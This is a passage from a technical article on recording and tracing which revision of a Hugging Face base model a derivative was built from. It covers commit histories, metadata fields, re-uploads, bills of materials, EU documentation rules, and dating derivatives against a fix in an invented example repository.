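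Tokenizer, template and configuration files are small, and developers often correct them soon after a release. Hugging Face's *Commit History* for Phi-3-mini lists two such corrections among the first ten commits. One updated `tokenizer.json` "to prevent any mismatch", and the other replaced the system role with the user role to improve the model's output. The *Commit History* for a sister repository in the Phi-3 family also lists both, plus corrections to the maximum input length and a setting called `rstrip`.

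The `rstrip` setting determines whether the tokenizer removes spaces and line breaks that follow a special marker. If a chat template puts a line break after the marker for the user's turn, the model receives that line break only when the setting is off. A model trained with one setting may do worse with the other, even though the prompt looks the same to a person reading it.

The developers labelled all four corrections "fix". They used the same label for README edits, including one that added a note about placeholder tokens. Another set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to 0.7 for the Hub's hosted inference service. This changed the model's behaviour on the website but not the weights that people downloaded.

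The release notes for the June weights do not contain the word "fix", so a search for it would find the corrections to spacing and documentation but miss the update that more than quadrupled the JSON score. Checking which files a commit changed is safer than relying on its title. The commit titles did give public notice of these corrections, but only people who open the history will see it.

A template correction can be hard to pass on because the old template may have affected a derivative's weights. In the invented repository of harbor-7b, commit C3 added a missing end-of-turn marker to the template. A builder who fine-tuned the model from C2 would have formatted the training conversations without that marker, so the training data had no examples of answers ending with it. If the builder later copies the corrected template into the derivative, the prompts will have the right format, but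 the model may still fail to stop at the end of an answer. The builder may have to repeat the fine-tuning with the new template.

For a quantized copy, replacing the template is usually enough, since quantization does not involve training on formatted conversations. But a GGUF file normally stores the template with the weights, so the builder has to republish the whole file, and its hash changes even if every weight stays the same.

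### Successors and version names

When a successor model has its own repository, readers can easily tell which model a derivative was built from if the derivative's documentation gives the full repository name. A shortened name such as "based on harbor" could mean either harbor-7b or harbor-7b-v2.

*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined how developers name model versions. The researchers collected data on 196,211 language models in March 2024 and kept the 52,227 whose original base model and size they could identify. Only 3,471 of these (6.64%) had a version such as "v1" or "v1.2" in their name. The search required a "v" before the number, so it would have missed a name like Llama-2. The researchers also found that many owners create a separate repository for each version.

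To see what changed between versions, one study randomly sampled 330 models with whole-number versions and 288 with decimal versions, then searched each owner's page for another version of the same model, preferably the one directly before or after. This produced 141 pairs of whole-number versions. The weight files differed in 67% of these pairs and in 48% of the decimal pairs. The original base model also differed in 13% of the whole-number pairs, so a flaw in v1's base may not be relevant to v2.

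Ajibode and colleagues compared file sizes to judge whether weight files had changed. Further training changes the values of the weights but usually not the size of the files, so this method could miss an update like Microsoft's. By contrast, converting weights from 32 to 16 bits halves the file size but barely changes the model's behaviour. So the 67% and 48% are not rates of retraining, which could be higher or lower.

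The researchers also compared the sizes of the pointer files, which changed in 50% of the whole-number pairs and 40% of the decimal pairs. But the hash in a pointer file has the same length whatever the weights are. Comparing the hashes would have revealed every changed file, including those whose size stayed the same.

The researchers found no other version to compare for 57% of the whole-number versions and 65% of the decimal ones. For example, one user had published `text_to_function_v2` but no v1. The researchers suggest that owners may have removed some of the missing versions. But owners may also have kept them private or published them under other names, so these percentages do not measure deletion.

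### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and names on a hosted service

DeepSeek often adds a date to the names of its new versions. The release list of DeepSeek (2026) includes DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, but also a "DeepSeek V3.1 Update" from September 2025, a month after the release of V3.1. A builder cannot tell from that title alone which files changed or which repository contains them.

DeepSeek published a preview of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026 and announced the general release on 13 August. TMTPost's *DeepSeekV4 Pro正式版深夜现身官网，测评超越Fable 5* reports that, according to DeepSeek's documentation for its API (the interface programs use to reach the hosted model), `deepseek-v4-pro` now referred to DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. Global Times' *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro model with stronger AI agent capabilities* also reports that the new version replaced the preview in the documentation. A program that kept using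 the same name would therefore have received answers from a different model.

The difference was large by DeepSeek's own measurements. On DeepSWE, a test of real software engineering problems, the preview scored 12.8 and the new version scored 62.7, according to Qazinform's *DeepSeek rolls out V4 Pro with advanced AI agents*. DeepSeek's cheaper V4 Flash model had also beaten the preview in several independent comparisons, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026). DeepSeek announced the change openly and presented it as an upgrade rather than a fix for a particular flaw.

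None of this establishes that DeepSeek replaced the preview weights in place on the Hub, because the API name is a setting on the company's servers and can change while the files in a repository stay the same. As of October 2026, a search had found no evidence either way. Comparing hashes of the weight files from before and after 13 August would show whether they were replaced. If they were, a derivative that names the repository could come from either version, but if DeepSeek published the new weights in a separate repository, the full repository name would be enough to identify the version.

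Other hosted models have changed under the same name. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* cites a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to tell whether numbers were prime. Their scores in June 2023 differed from those in March by as much as 60%. Neither GPT-3.5 version is still available.

The search also found no commit history from 2025 or 2026 in which a developer replaced weights, a tokenizer or a chat template under an unchanged name. The search was not exhaustive, so developers may still be making such changes.

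### Renamed, deleted and rewritten repositories

Renaming a repository changes neither its files nor its commit hashes. If example-lab renamed itself harbor-ai, each revision's package URL would have a new owner name but the same 40-character commit hash after the `@`. A program that compares whole package URLs would treat the old and new URLs as different models, while one that compares only commit hashes would match them. An advisory should therefore list both names. The hosting site may redirect the old name to the new one, but a name in a derivative's documentation stays as the builder wrote it.

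If an owner deletes the base repository, adapters published without the base weights stop working unless the user has or can find a copy of the base. Investigators also lose the commit history and the original file hashes unless someone recorded them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* advises scientists to note when and where they downloaded a model and to keep a copy if they have the resources.

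If the hosting site lets someone else register the name of a deleted account, the new owner can create a repository with the same address as the old one. Scripts and adapters that load the base by name would then download the new owner's files, which could be harmless, broken or malicious. Requesting the base by its full commit hash protects against this, because the new repository does not contain the old commit and the download fails.

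A reused name can also cause errors in an affected range. If the new owner of `example-lab/harbor-7b` uploads the flawed weights W1 again, the Git test classifies the new commit as not vulnerable, just as it misses a re-upload under another name.

Owners can also rewrite a repository's history, for example by squashing, which replaces a series of commits with a single commit that has the same final files. If example-lab squashed harbor-7b's six commits, `main` would point to one new commit, S, with the corrected weights W2 and the second chat template, T2. Someone who downloaded the model from `main` would notice no difference. But the old weights, the date W2 replaced them and all six original hashes would be missing from the visible history. If a builder had recorded C2 as the base of a derivative, nobody could find that commit in the branch's history any more.

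Squashing a repository's history can make a correct advisory misleading. If example-lab had squashed the repository at C3, before it corrected the weights, the new commit would contain the flawed W1 but have no ancestors, so the Git test would again report it as not vulnerable. After any history rewrite, the advisory's publisher has to add the new commit hashes to the record.

A hash may be missing because the owner rewrote the history, or because the builder mistyped it or took it from a re-upload. An older clone containing the commit would confirm a rewrite, as would a snapshot folder named after the commit in someone's download cache.

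### How often developers replace weights

Researchers have counted changes in many model repositories, but their counts do not measure how often developers replace weights that others have already built on. Castaño and colleagues analysed about 380,000 models with over 2.5 million commits, using data from November 2023. They counted 137,669 edits to `pytorch_model.bin` weight files and 184,631 to `config.json` files.

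These numbers seem to include first uploads. The researchers also counted 381,570 edits to `.gitattributes`, a small settings file normally added in a repository's first commit. That is almost exactly one edit per model, which would make sense if creating the file counted as an edit. If so, an unknown share of the 137,669 edits to weight files were also first uploads and didn't replace any earlier weights.

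Castaño and colleagues also used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to classify 235,128 commits from a random sample of 50,000 models. It was given each commit's title, message and list of changed files, along with the edits to JSON files such as `config.json`. They revised its instructions until its labels closely matched their own on samples of 35 commits. The most common types were "training infrastructure" (73,438 commits), "output data" (72,393) and "project metadata" (64,377).

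No commit type is specific to replaced weights. In one of the researchers' examples, a commit that added a new weight file counts as "output data". Gemini's input did not include the contents of the weight files, so it could not distinguish retrained weights from the same weights in another format. In the study, about 40% of commits made more than a week after the previous one concerned documentation, which suggests that many late commits leave the weights unchanged.

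Castaño and colleagues did examine the weights for a much smaller group of models. They downloaded 173 tagged releases of 27 models and compared the names, shapes, number types and average values of the tensors. Between releases, developers had mostly changed the values of the weights and kept the model's structure, which is direct evidence that developers publish new weights in an existing repository. But only about 550 of the 380,000 models had any tagged releases, and the researchers chose from those with at least five. Developers who tag releases this consistently may not be typical, and their tags make old versions easy to find.

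A 2024 study of version names by Ajibode and colleagues counted 1,282,874 file changes in 52,227 repositories. The results show that 524,419 of these, or 40.87%, were changes to weight files. The abstract instead gives 40.87% as the share of weight-file changes that names and documentation fail to reflect, but the figure does not measure how many of those changes the developers announced.

The count of 524,419 weight-file changes, too, probably includes first uploads. The researchers report an average of 12 such changes per repository that had any, which implies about 43,700 repositories, or 84% of the sample. That is far more than are likely to have replaced their weights. The same calculation for documentation gives about 34,000 repositories, close to the 67% that had a model card. The paper's table gives a lower share for weight files, 32.81% of models, but the percentages for its five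 file types add up to 100%. They cannot be shares of all repositories, because most repositories contain several types of file.

The number of changed files is also a poor guide to the number of weight revisions. A developer who splits a model over six files, uploads it once and later replaces all six has made 12 file changes but only two weight revisions. Some training scripts upload unfinished weights at regular intervals, which creates many revisions that hardly anyone will build on. If an owner squashes the commit history, anyone who later counts revisions will get too low a number, because the removed versions no longer appear in it.

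Directly counting the models whose weights were replaced would require the SHA-256 hash of every weight file at every commit. Researchers could exclude first uploads, group files that belong to the same model, and use tensor hashes to distinguish new weights from format conversions. None of these studies did this, so the share of models with replaced weights remains unknown.

### Corrections on GitHub that have not reached the Hub

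Many developers keep their training code on GitHub and publish the weights on the Hugging Face Hub. In *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) compared the timing of commits on the two sites for 904 models in 325 families, each with its code in one GitHub repository. Hub activity followed GitHub activity by an average of 15.82 days. In the most common pattern (39.4%), activity on the two sites overlapped little, delays were long, and often one site stayed active while the other was idle.

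One example is an Indonesian language model, `cahya/bert-base-indonesian-522M`. Its developer created the Hub repository on 23 June 2020 and didn't change it again until 22 September. During July and August, commits on GitHub updated the model card, corrected model names, changed the base model in the code and added a training script. The few later changes on the Hub mainly involved configuration files and converted weights, so some of the information there stayed out of date.

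Ajibode and colleagues measured when commits happened, not whether a particular change reached the other site, so their average of 15.82 days is not the time a fix takes to arrive. Some fixes may never arrive. A correction to the training code also has no effect on published weights until someone retrains the model and uploads the result. If a developer announces a fix on GitHub on 1 March and uploads new weights to the Hub on 17 March, a derivative built from a Hub download on 10 March still has the old weights. The range of affected revisions therefore has to end at the Hub commit that contains the new files.

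## What derivatives record about their base

Builders can record a derivative's base in its model card, its configuration files, the weight file itself or a separate bill of materials. Most of these hold only a repository name. A few have a field for a commit hash, which stays empty unless the builder or a tool fills it in.

| Place | Content | Who writes it | Does it identify the revision? |
|---|---|---|---|
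| `base_model` in the model card | One repository name, or a list for a merge | The builder or an upload library | No |
| `base_model_relation` in the model card | "finetune", "adapter", "quantized" or "merge" | The Hub infers it, and the builder can override it | No |
| `new_version` in the older model's card | The successor's repository name | The older model's owner | No |
| `_name_or_path` in `config.json` | The name or folder from which the builder loaded the model | The library that saves the model | No |
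| `base_model_name_or_path` in an adapter's configuration | The base's name or folder | The adapter library | No |
| `revision` in an adapter's configuration | A branch, tag or commit hash, or `null` | The adapter library or the builder | Only if it holds a commit hash |
| Base-model fields in a GGUF file | Name, version and repository address | The conversion program | Only if someone enters a commit hash |
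| Bill of materials | Names, versions and file hashes | The builder or a tool | Only if someone enters a commit hash or file hashes |

### Fields in the model card

A model's README on the Hugging Face Hub can begin with a block of metadata. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes `base_model` as a field for the base's repository name, such as `HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta`, or for a list of every source model in a merge. The guide describes no field for the base's revision. If two source models each had two weight revisions, the same list of names would fit four different merges.

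The builder can type the name or enter it in a form on the website. Many libraries also add metadata automatically when they upload a model. The Hub then shows the base on the derivative's page and lets users search for all models with that base listed. The guide mentions no check that the weights came from that base, so the field is the builder's own claim.

The `base_model_relation` field shows what kind of derivative a model is, which determines whether a later fix to the base can affect it. The field does not narrow down which revision of the base the model was built from.

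The `new_version` field goes in the older model's card and links to its successor. In Hugging Face's example, the card of `l3utterfly/mistral-7b-v0.1-layla-v3` links to the v4 repository. If v4's card also has a `new_version`, the Hub follows the chain and shows the latest model. The field can't describe an in-place re-release, because the old and new weights have the same repository name.

Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises developers to use separate repositories for different weights and to link an older model to its update. If everyone did this, the repository name in `base_model` would usually be enough to identify the weights. But some developers update weights in the same repository, as Microsoft did with Phi-3-mini. The checklist also advises publishers of derivatives to name the base model, but it does not advise them to record its revision.

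Builders can still publish the commit hash in the README's text or in a custom tag, since the Hub accepts any tag. A tag such as `base-revision:<hash>` would help a person who opens the page, but a program would find it only if the program's author knew to look for that tag.

A builder can also change `base_model` after uploading the weights. Anyone who relies on the field should check the README's earlier versions, because the builder may have corrected the base name.

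### The name in config.json

Many versions of Transformers, though not all, write a `_name_or_path` field to `config.json` when they save a model. The field contains whatever the builder passed to the loading function. For a model loaded from the Hub, this is a repository name, but for one loaded from disk it may be a path such as `/data/models/base`, which doesn't identify the base model to anyone else.

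The field can still help check the model card. If a card names `example-lab/harbor-7b` but `config.json` contains `quickmirror/harbor-7b`, the builder probably trained from a re-upload and credited the original developer. The investigator then has to find out which revision the re-upload contains.

Neither name includes a commit. In the forum post *How can I make my Hugging Face fine-tuned model's config.json file reference*, a user asks how to make the file refer to a specific revision of the original model. At least one builder, then, wanted to record the revision and did not know how, though the library may have a way to do it.

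### Adapter configurations

An adapter's configuration has a separate `revision` field. It can still be empty, as in these lines from a real `adapter_config.json` on the Hub:

```json
{
  "auto_mapping": {
    "base_model_class": "RevisedGPT2",
    "parent_library": "__main__"
  },
  "base_model_name_or_path": null,
  "peft_type": "LORA",
  "r": 8,
  "revision": null,
  "target_modules": ["c_fc", "c_proj", "c_attn"]
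}
```

The file describes a rank-8 LoRA adapter that changes three kinds of layer. The fields for the base model's name and revision are `null`, meaning empty. The class name suggests that the base is a modified GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Python uses `__main__` for the script that is currently running, so the builder apparently defined the model in their own script. Without that script and the base weights, nobody else can reliably reassemble the model.

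This example is unusual because the base model's name is missing as well as its revision. An adapter for a standard model normally includes the name of its base. If only `revision` is `null`, users get the current version of `main`.

A filled-in `revision` field may not load the right base either. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, a guide to using adapters with Transformers, does not mention `revision` when it explains how the loading function finds the base. A user who needs a particular revision should therefore load the base by its full commit hash and then attach the adapter.

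An adapter's files do not include the base model, so a builder who deletes the downloaded base after training may have no evidence left of which revision it was.

### Whether training tools save the commit

A training tool could automatically copy the base model's commit hash from the download cache into the derivative's files.

Builders should not assume that their tool records the exact base revision. The example code in Hugging Face's adapter guide loads `google/gemma-2-2b` by name, adds an adapter, trains it and saves the result. It never sets a revision, and the guide includes no guarantee that the saved files will contain the commit that `main` pointed to. Other tools, or later versions of the same tool, may behave differently.

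A builder can test a tool in a few minutes:

1. Load a small model from `main` and note the commit hash in the name of its snapshot folder.
2. Train it for one step and save it in the usual way.
3. Search the saved text files, including the README, for the hash.

If the hash is missing, the tool did not record it in a form readers can easily find. The builder can pass a full commit hash when loading the base and copy it into the derivative's documentation. Loading by that hash also ensures that a second training run starts from the same files.

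### Quantized copies and GGUF files

GGUF is a file format for running models on personal computers. It stores the weights and their metadata together, so copying the file also copies any information about the base. Its metadata fields include each base model's name, organization, version and repository address. The version field is free text, so it could hold a commit hash, but "v1" would also be valid.

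The base named in a GGUF file may also be one step too far back. Suppose a builder fine-tunes harbor-7b into clinic-notes-7b, and someone else converts clinic-notes-7b to GGUF. If the conversion program copies the `base_model` field from the model card, the file will name harbor-7b as its base. But the weights were converted from a particular revision of clinic-notes-7b, which may have changed since its release.

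Even careful users of GGUF files often record the revision of the copy but not of the base model. Chauhan and Pendyala (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy*, tested whether 15 open-weight models could steer web traffic away from faulty servers. Their appendix lists each GGUF file's repository, number format, commit and download date. One entry is `unsloth/Qwen3-4B-GGUF`, BF16, commit `22c9fc8`, downloaded on 8 June 2025.

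A commit identifies a file much more precisely than a model name does, and it lets other researchers find the same file as long as the commit remains available. However, `22c9fc8` is a commit in Unsloth's repository, which holds the copy. The table does not give the revision of Qwen's original repository from which Unsloth made it. Twelve of the 15 files came from Unsloth. The other three came from IBM's own GGUF repositories. IBM published both the originals and the copies, but the commits for these three files do not identify the original's revision either.

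A missing record of a derivative's exact base can limit what an experiment shows. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) studies a type of safety filter that uses a model's internal activity to detect harmful requests. One comparison used 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, but Schwarz reports that the available records did not establish how the two sets of weights were related. He therefore treats them as separate implementations and does not attribute differences between their results to the lower precision.

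If both versions had come from the same weight revision, that explanation could have been tested. When the source revision is unknown, a difference could also come from an update to the original model. Schwarz's published materials record the revisions of model checkpoints, but recording each model's revision is not enough if nothing links the copy to its source.

### Re-uploads

Every re-upload adds a step that a derivative's record has to cover. Suppose a publisher called QuickMirror downloads commit C2 of harbor-7b, which contains the flawed weights W1, and uploads the files to its own repository. The upload creates a new commit, K1. A builder then fine-tunes the copy and correctly records `quickmirror/harbor-7b` at K1 as the base.

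Anyone can now find the exact files the builder used if K1 still exists. But an advisory for harbor-7b lists C1 to C3 as affected, and K1 is not among them. K1 pins the copy but doesn't show whether it contains W1 or W2. To find out, someone has to check QuickMirror's own record of its source or compare the copied files with the original.

The re-upload date does not show which revision of harbor-7b QuickMirror copied. Even if QuickMirror uploaded the files in April, after the March fix, it may have downloaded them in February. It may also have replaced its files later, in which case K1 and a newer commit, K2, could correspond to different revisions.

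The record also needs to pair each hash with its repository. If a builder listed K1 under the original model's name, K1 would look like a commit that the developer had removed.

Re-uploads can also preserve evidence. If example-lab deletes harbor-7b, QuickMirror's copy may be the only public source of the old weights. An exact record of K1 is then more useful than a record of C2, because people can still download K1's files. Ideally, the builder records both.

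### How many models declare a base

*Base model explorer*, a tool for browsing related models on the Hub, counts 334,360 models with information about their base, out of 888,983 (37.61%). The page is undated, but the figure is probably well out of date, since a 2026 study puts the Hub's total at more than two million models.

The 37.61% is also not the share of derivatives that declare their base, because the tool counts models trained from scratch, which have no base to name, together with derivatives whose builders left the field empty. Calculating that share would require a sample of models whose origin is known from other evidence.

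The declarations are concentrated on a few popular models. The top base in the tool's ranking has 36,443 models listed under it, about 11% of all models with a declared base. A flaw in one revision of such a model could affect thousands of derivatives.

The tool does not count how many builders recorded a revision. A useful count would cover README text and adapter configurations as well as metadata. It would also separate full commit hashes from branch names, because an adapter whose `revision` is `main` is not pinned to an exact revision.

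### Tracing 16,977 flagged models by name

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) used these declarations to trace the derivatives of models with known security problems. They started with 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in its database by January 2026. The problems included backdoors hidden in a model's structure and files that can run malicious code when loaded.

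The researchers then collected `base_model` tags through the Hub's programming interface and followed them in both directions:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged models that declare a parent | 3,765 (22.2%) |
| Different parent models | 530 |
| Flagged models with at least one declared child | 136 (0.8%) |
| Declared children | 419 |
| Children that the database had also flagged | 43 |
| Downloads of all the children | 22,963 |

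Four models account for 206 of the 419 children: `Ultralytics/YOLO11` (100), `IAmSkyDra/BARTBana_v5` (50), `medalpaca/medalpaca-7b` (32) and `lxyuan/distilbert-student` (24). The total therefore depends heavily on whether the builders of a few model families filled in the field.

The count of 419 probably understates the real number of derivatives, because it omits children that have no `base_model` tag or whose tag points to a re-upload. The table counts only direct children, so finding later generations would require repeating the search from each child.

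The 43 flagged children are about 10% of the total, but this figure doesn't measure how often flaws pass from parent to child, because a child without a flag may be safe or may not have been scanned. Nguyen and colleagues report that most of the 24 children of `distilbert-student` had not been scanned, although several triggered warnings.

The database had flagged `distilbert-student` because its weight file could run arbitrary code. Only four of its children use the safer Safetensors format, while the others use the older `.bin` format. The `.bin` children do not necessarily contain the malicious content, because fine-tuning normally ends with the library writing a new file from the trained tensors, and that file need not include code hidden in the old one. But the code may have run on the builder's computer when they loaded the parent, so the builder has reason to check that machine too.

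Tracing by name works well as a first step. If every revision of a model has a flaw, the models that declare it as their base are the ones to examine first, and their builders are the people to warn. It also requires no large downloads, since the tags are available without the weights.

A warning based on the tag can't be limited to one revision, because derivatives built before and after an owner replaced a dangerous file have the same tag. The 419 models are declared descendants of flagged repositories, but the tags don't show how many were built from a flagged file.

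### Unpinned versions in application code

Code that uses models often leaves out the version as well. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) searched 692 open-source projects for coding practices that make programs that use language models less reliable. One was calling a model by a name that can later refer to a different version, such as `gpt-4o`, when a fixed version such as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` was available.

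Their tool found at least one unpinned model in 381 projects (55.06%). It reported 15,100 cases in 5,543 files, more than for any of the other eight practices. To check the tool, annotators labelled a sample of files by hand without seeing its results. The tool flagged 97 cases in the sample, 84 of them correctly, and missed 14 others. Its total was close to the true count of 98 because the 13 false alarms nearly offset the 14 missed cases.

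The tool reads one file at a time, so it can wrongly report a model as unpinned when the project sets the version in another file or when the program starts. The results also cover applications that use models rather than derivatives, and they combine models on company servers with models from hubs such as Hugging Face. The 55% suggests that many developers leave the version to a provider's default, but it is not the share of derivatives built from an unpinned base.

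Nguyen and colleagues also looked at how developers load flagged models. They extracted the most common patterns around the model's name in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories. None of these patterns included a check of where the model came from, though this method could miss a check that only a few developers use.

### Bills of materials and signatures

A bill of materials can record more than a model card can, in a form that programs can process. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, were originally for software but now also cover AI models. Both can store file hashes and describe how components are related. CycloneDX has a `pedigree` section for a component's ancestors, where a builder could list harbor-7b with the hashes of its weight files and a package URL that includes the commit.

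The formats provide space for the revision but do not ensure that anyone records it. A bill of materials that lists only "harbor-7b, version 1" does not identify the exact revision, just as a model card with the same entry would not. A tool that generates the bill of materials from the model card can't recover a revision the card omits.

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a bill of materials for AI systems in which publishers sign the individual records. To sign a record, a publisher hashes it and processes the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed the record and that it has not changed since.

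In TAIBOM, separate records describe the training data, the training code, the resulting weights and the program that runs the model. Each has a hash, and links between the records lead from the finished system back to its sources. If someone replaces the weights after the publisher has signed the record, their hash no longer matches the one in the record.

Safronov and colleagues compare TAIBOM with model cards, CycloneDX and SPDX on four tasks, including detecting altered files and finding systems affected by a new CVE. They conclude that the existing formats lack signed links between the stages of building a model. They based the comparison on their own assessment of features and did not measure how well people could trace real models with each format.

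The CVE task concerns flaws in the software used to train or run a model. Tracing a flaw in base weights would also require a link to those weights in the derivative's record. TAIBOM's description has no dedicated link of this kind, but a builder might be able to record the base weights as another input with its own hash.

A signature shows who made a statement, but the statement can still be false. If a builder believes that a re-upload contains C5 when it contains C2, the signed record will contain the same mistake. Others can use the hashes to check the claim against the original files.

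### Documentation duties in the EU

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for meeting duties under the AI Act, includes a July 2025 model documentation form with an entry for model dependencies. If a model is a modified version of an earlier general-purpose model, the provider enters the earlier model's name, and its version if more than one has been on the market.

This goes further than the Hub's `base_model` field by covering versions explicitly, but the entry does not require a commit hash. A provider that started from Phi-3-mini could write "June 2024 version", which would distinguish the new weights from the original ones but would not show whether the base revision included a later correction to the template or tokenizer.

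Many derivatives on the Hub also fall outside these duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The AI Act also exempts many models with free and open-source licences from the documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risks. Someone who fine-tunes a small model at home will therefore rarely have to complete the form.

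### A minimal lineage record

A builder can avoid most of these gaps with a short text file in the derivative's repository. Suppose Clinicsoft, an invented company, fine-tunes harbor-7b to summarize medical notes. It uses commit C2, whose full hash begins with `3f9c1e7`. The record could look like this:

```yaml
derivative: clinicsoft/clinic-notes-7b
relation: finetune
base:
  repository: example-lab/harbor-7b
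  revision: 3f9c1e7ab2d04586c7e19f0a4d83b5621e7fc094
  downloaded_from: example-lab/harbor-7b
  downloaded_on: 2026-02-11
  weight_files_sha256:
    model-00001-of-00002.safetensors: 9b1f04c7e2a85d36f0c4719be8d25a6037fce1942db86a50c3e79f1485ad20b6
    model-00002-of-00002.safetensors: 4e7ac2d9105b8f63ad92e70c368f14b5c07d5ea192f643b80eb1d7c57a386f29
chat_template: copied unchanged from the base revision
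```

A reader can tell from the repository and revision whether the base is in an affected range. Here they show that Clinicsoft started from the flawed weights W1. The last line shows that the derivative also has the old chat template, which lacks the end-of-turn marker that example-lab added in C3. Clinicsoft would therefore need to check both problems.

The file hashes remain useful if example-lab rewrites its history or deletes the repository. They also help with re-uploads. If Clinicsoft had used QuickMirror's copy, it would enter QuickMirror's repository and commit under `downloaded_from`. If it did not know which revision QuickMirror had copied, it should write `unknown` under `revision`, and someone could identify the revision later by matching the hashes.

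A merge needs one `base` block for each source model. For a separate adapter, the builder should also put the commit hash in the `revision` field of `adapter_config.json`. Someone who quantizes clinic-notes-7b should name its exact revision as the base and keep Clinicsoft's record, so readers can follow both steps back to harbor-7b.

The record should change in the same commit as the weights. If Clinicsoft later repeats the fine-tuning on W2 and uploads the result to the same repository, the new commit will contain the new weights and a record of their base revision, and the old commit will still describe the old weights correctly. The record can't include the hash of its own commit, because adding the hash would change the file and therefore the hash. Anyone who builds on clinic-notes-7b has to copy the commit hash from the repository's history into their own record.

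## Narrowing the revision down by dates and copied files

When a derivative's documentation names its base but not the revision, an investigator can start with the date the derivative's weights appeared and the small files its builder copied. Neither check requires downloading weights. Every revision of the base is a candidate until the evidence rules it out.

Suppose example-lab published the six commits of its invented model harbor-7b on these dates in 2026:

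| Commit | Date | Weights | Chat template | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 12 January | W1 (flawed) | T1 | old |
| C2 | 20 January | W1 (flawed) | T1 | old |
| C3 | 16 February | W1 (flawed) | T2 | old |
| C4 | 10 March | W2 (corrected) | T2 | old |
| C5 | 11 March | W2 (corrected) | T2 | old |
| C6 | 2 April | W2 (corrected) | T2 | new |

### Derivatives uploaded before and after the fix

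A builder can't use a base revision that doesn't exist yet, so every revision published after the derivative's weights is ruled out. A derivative whose weights appeared on 5 March could come from C1, C2 or C3. All three contain W1, so its base is in the affected range.

This conclusion holds only if the dates are true and nobody had the corrected weights before 10 March. The developer may have put them on its own website first, given them to partners, or left them in an open pull request, where anyone could download them. Some models appear in one place well before another. Ajibode and colleagues cite `Efficient-Large-Model/VILA1.5-13b`, which was on the Hub before its developers added the code to GitHub in bulk. The cut-off should be the earliest date on which the builder could have obtained the fix from any source. Example-lab's own quantized copies need a separate check, because the lab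 had W2 before it published the commit.

When the two dates are close, different time zones can make them appear in the wrong order. Git stores a date as seconds since 1970 plus an offset from UTC, as Git's *Date Formats* explains. If a builder in Los Angeles uploads a derivative at 23:30 on 9 March, the time in UTC is 06:30 on 10 March. If example-lab published C4 at 02:00 UTC that day, the derivative came four and a half hours after the fix, although its local date is a day earlier.

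Although an upload date before the fix shows that the base was flawed, a later date doesn't show that it was corrected. If the weights appeared on 20 April, all six commits are still candidates, because the builder may have downloaded harbor-7b in February and spent two months on the training data. The builder may also have used someone's re-upload of the old weights, or started from another derivative made from W1.

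Copies of software have the same problem. In *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks*, Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2022) traced 47 Bitcoin patches into five cryptocurrencies that had copied Bitcoin's code. Most of the patches arrived long after Bitcoin's own fix, some of them years later. So a project could publish new code long after Bitcoin fixed a flaw and still have that flaw.

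### The chance that a later derivative predates the fix

For derivatives published after the fix, an investigator can estimate how likely they are to contain the old weights. The estimate depends on the publication lag, *L*, which is the number of days between downloading the base and publishing the derivative. If a derivative appeared *d* days after the fix, its builder downloaded the base before the fix only if *L* is greater than *d*:

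P(download before the fix) = P(*L* > *d*)

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of builders publish more than 20 days after downloading. A derivative published 20 days after the fix then has about a 30% chance of being built from the old weights. Among 200 such derivatives, about 60 would have a flawed base. If 10% of builders take more than 60 days, a derivative published 60 days after the fix still has about a 10% chance of being built from the old weights.

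The calculation assumes that builders download the base at a steady rate. If downloads double after the fix because it attracts attention, more of the derivatives published on day 20 come from new downloads, and the chance falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 2 × 0.7), or about 18%. If downloads halve because interest in the model is fading, the chance rises to about 46%.

It also assumes that everyone who downloads after the fix gets the corrected weights. If one in ten of them uses an old re-upload or deliberately requests the old revision, the chance of a flawed base rises from 30% to 37%, because a tenth of the remaining 70% also has the old weights. Finally, the derivative has to be typical of the group the 30% is based on. Quantizing a model can take minutes and fine-tuning can take weeks, so each kind of derivative needs its own figure.

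To replace the invented share, researchers would need the download and upload dates for a large sample of derivatives. Download dates could come from lineage records, training logs or a survey of builders. As of October 2026, a search had found no study that measured the lag between the two dates.

The closest existing data come from *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (2025), which counted the days from each base model's release. It examined only derivatives of Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI models that improved on earlier benchmark scores. After adjusting for the number of derivatives, it found that the community seemed to exhaust most beneficial approaches in about a month. But if a builder downloads a model on day 25 and publishes a derivative on day 28, the study would count 28 days, although only three passed between download and publication.

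*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the Hub and linked fine-tuned models to their parents. Its family trees could provide the sample, but the links do not include download dates. Researchers could estimate those dates for some derivatives by matching copied files.

### Matching copied files to the base's history

Builders often publish the base's tokenizer, configuration, chat template and default generation settings (such as temperature) unchanged. *Delta Tokenizer* (2026), a project to speed up tokenization, lists 146 public repositories whose tokenizer file had the same SHA-256 hash as one of eleven reference files in August 2026. Most of these repositories contain other sizes, later versions or quantized releases of the same model lines. The list includes only matches, so it doesn't show what share of all derivatives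 have a copied tokenizer.

An investigator can match such files to the base's history as follows:

1. Find the commit in the derivative's repository that added its current weights, and list the small files as they were at that commit.
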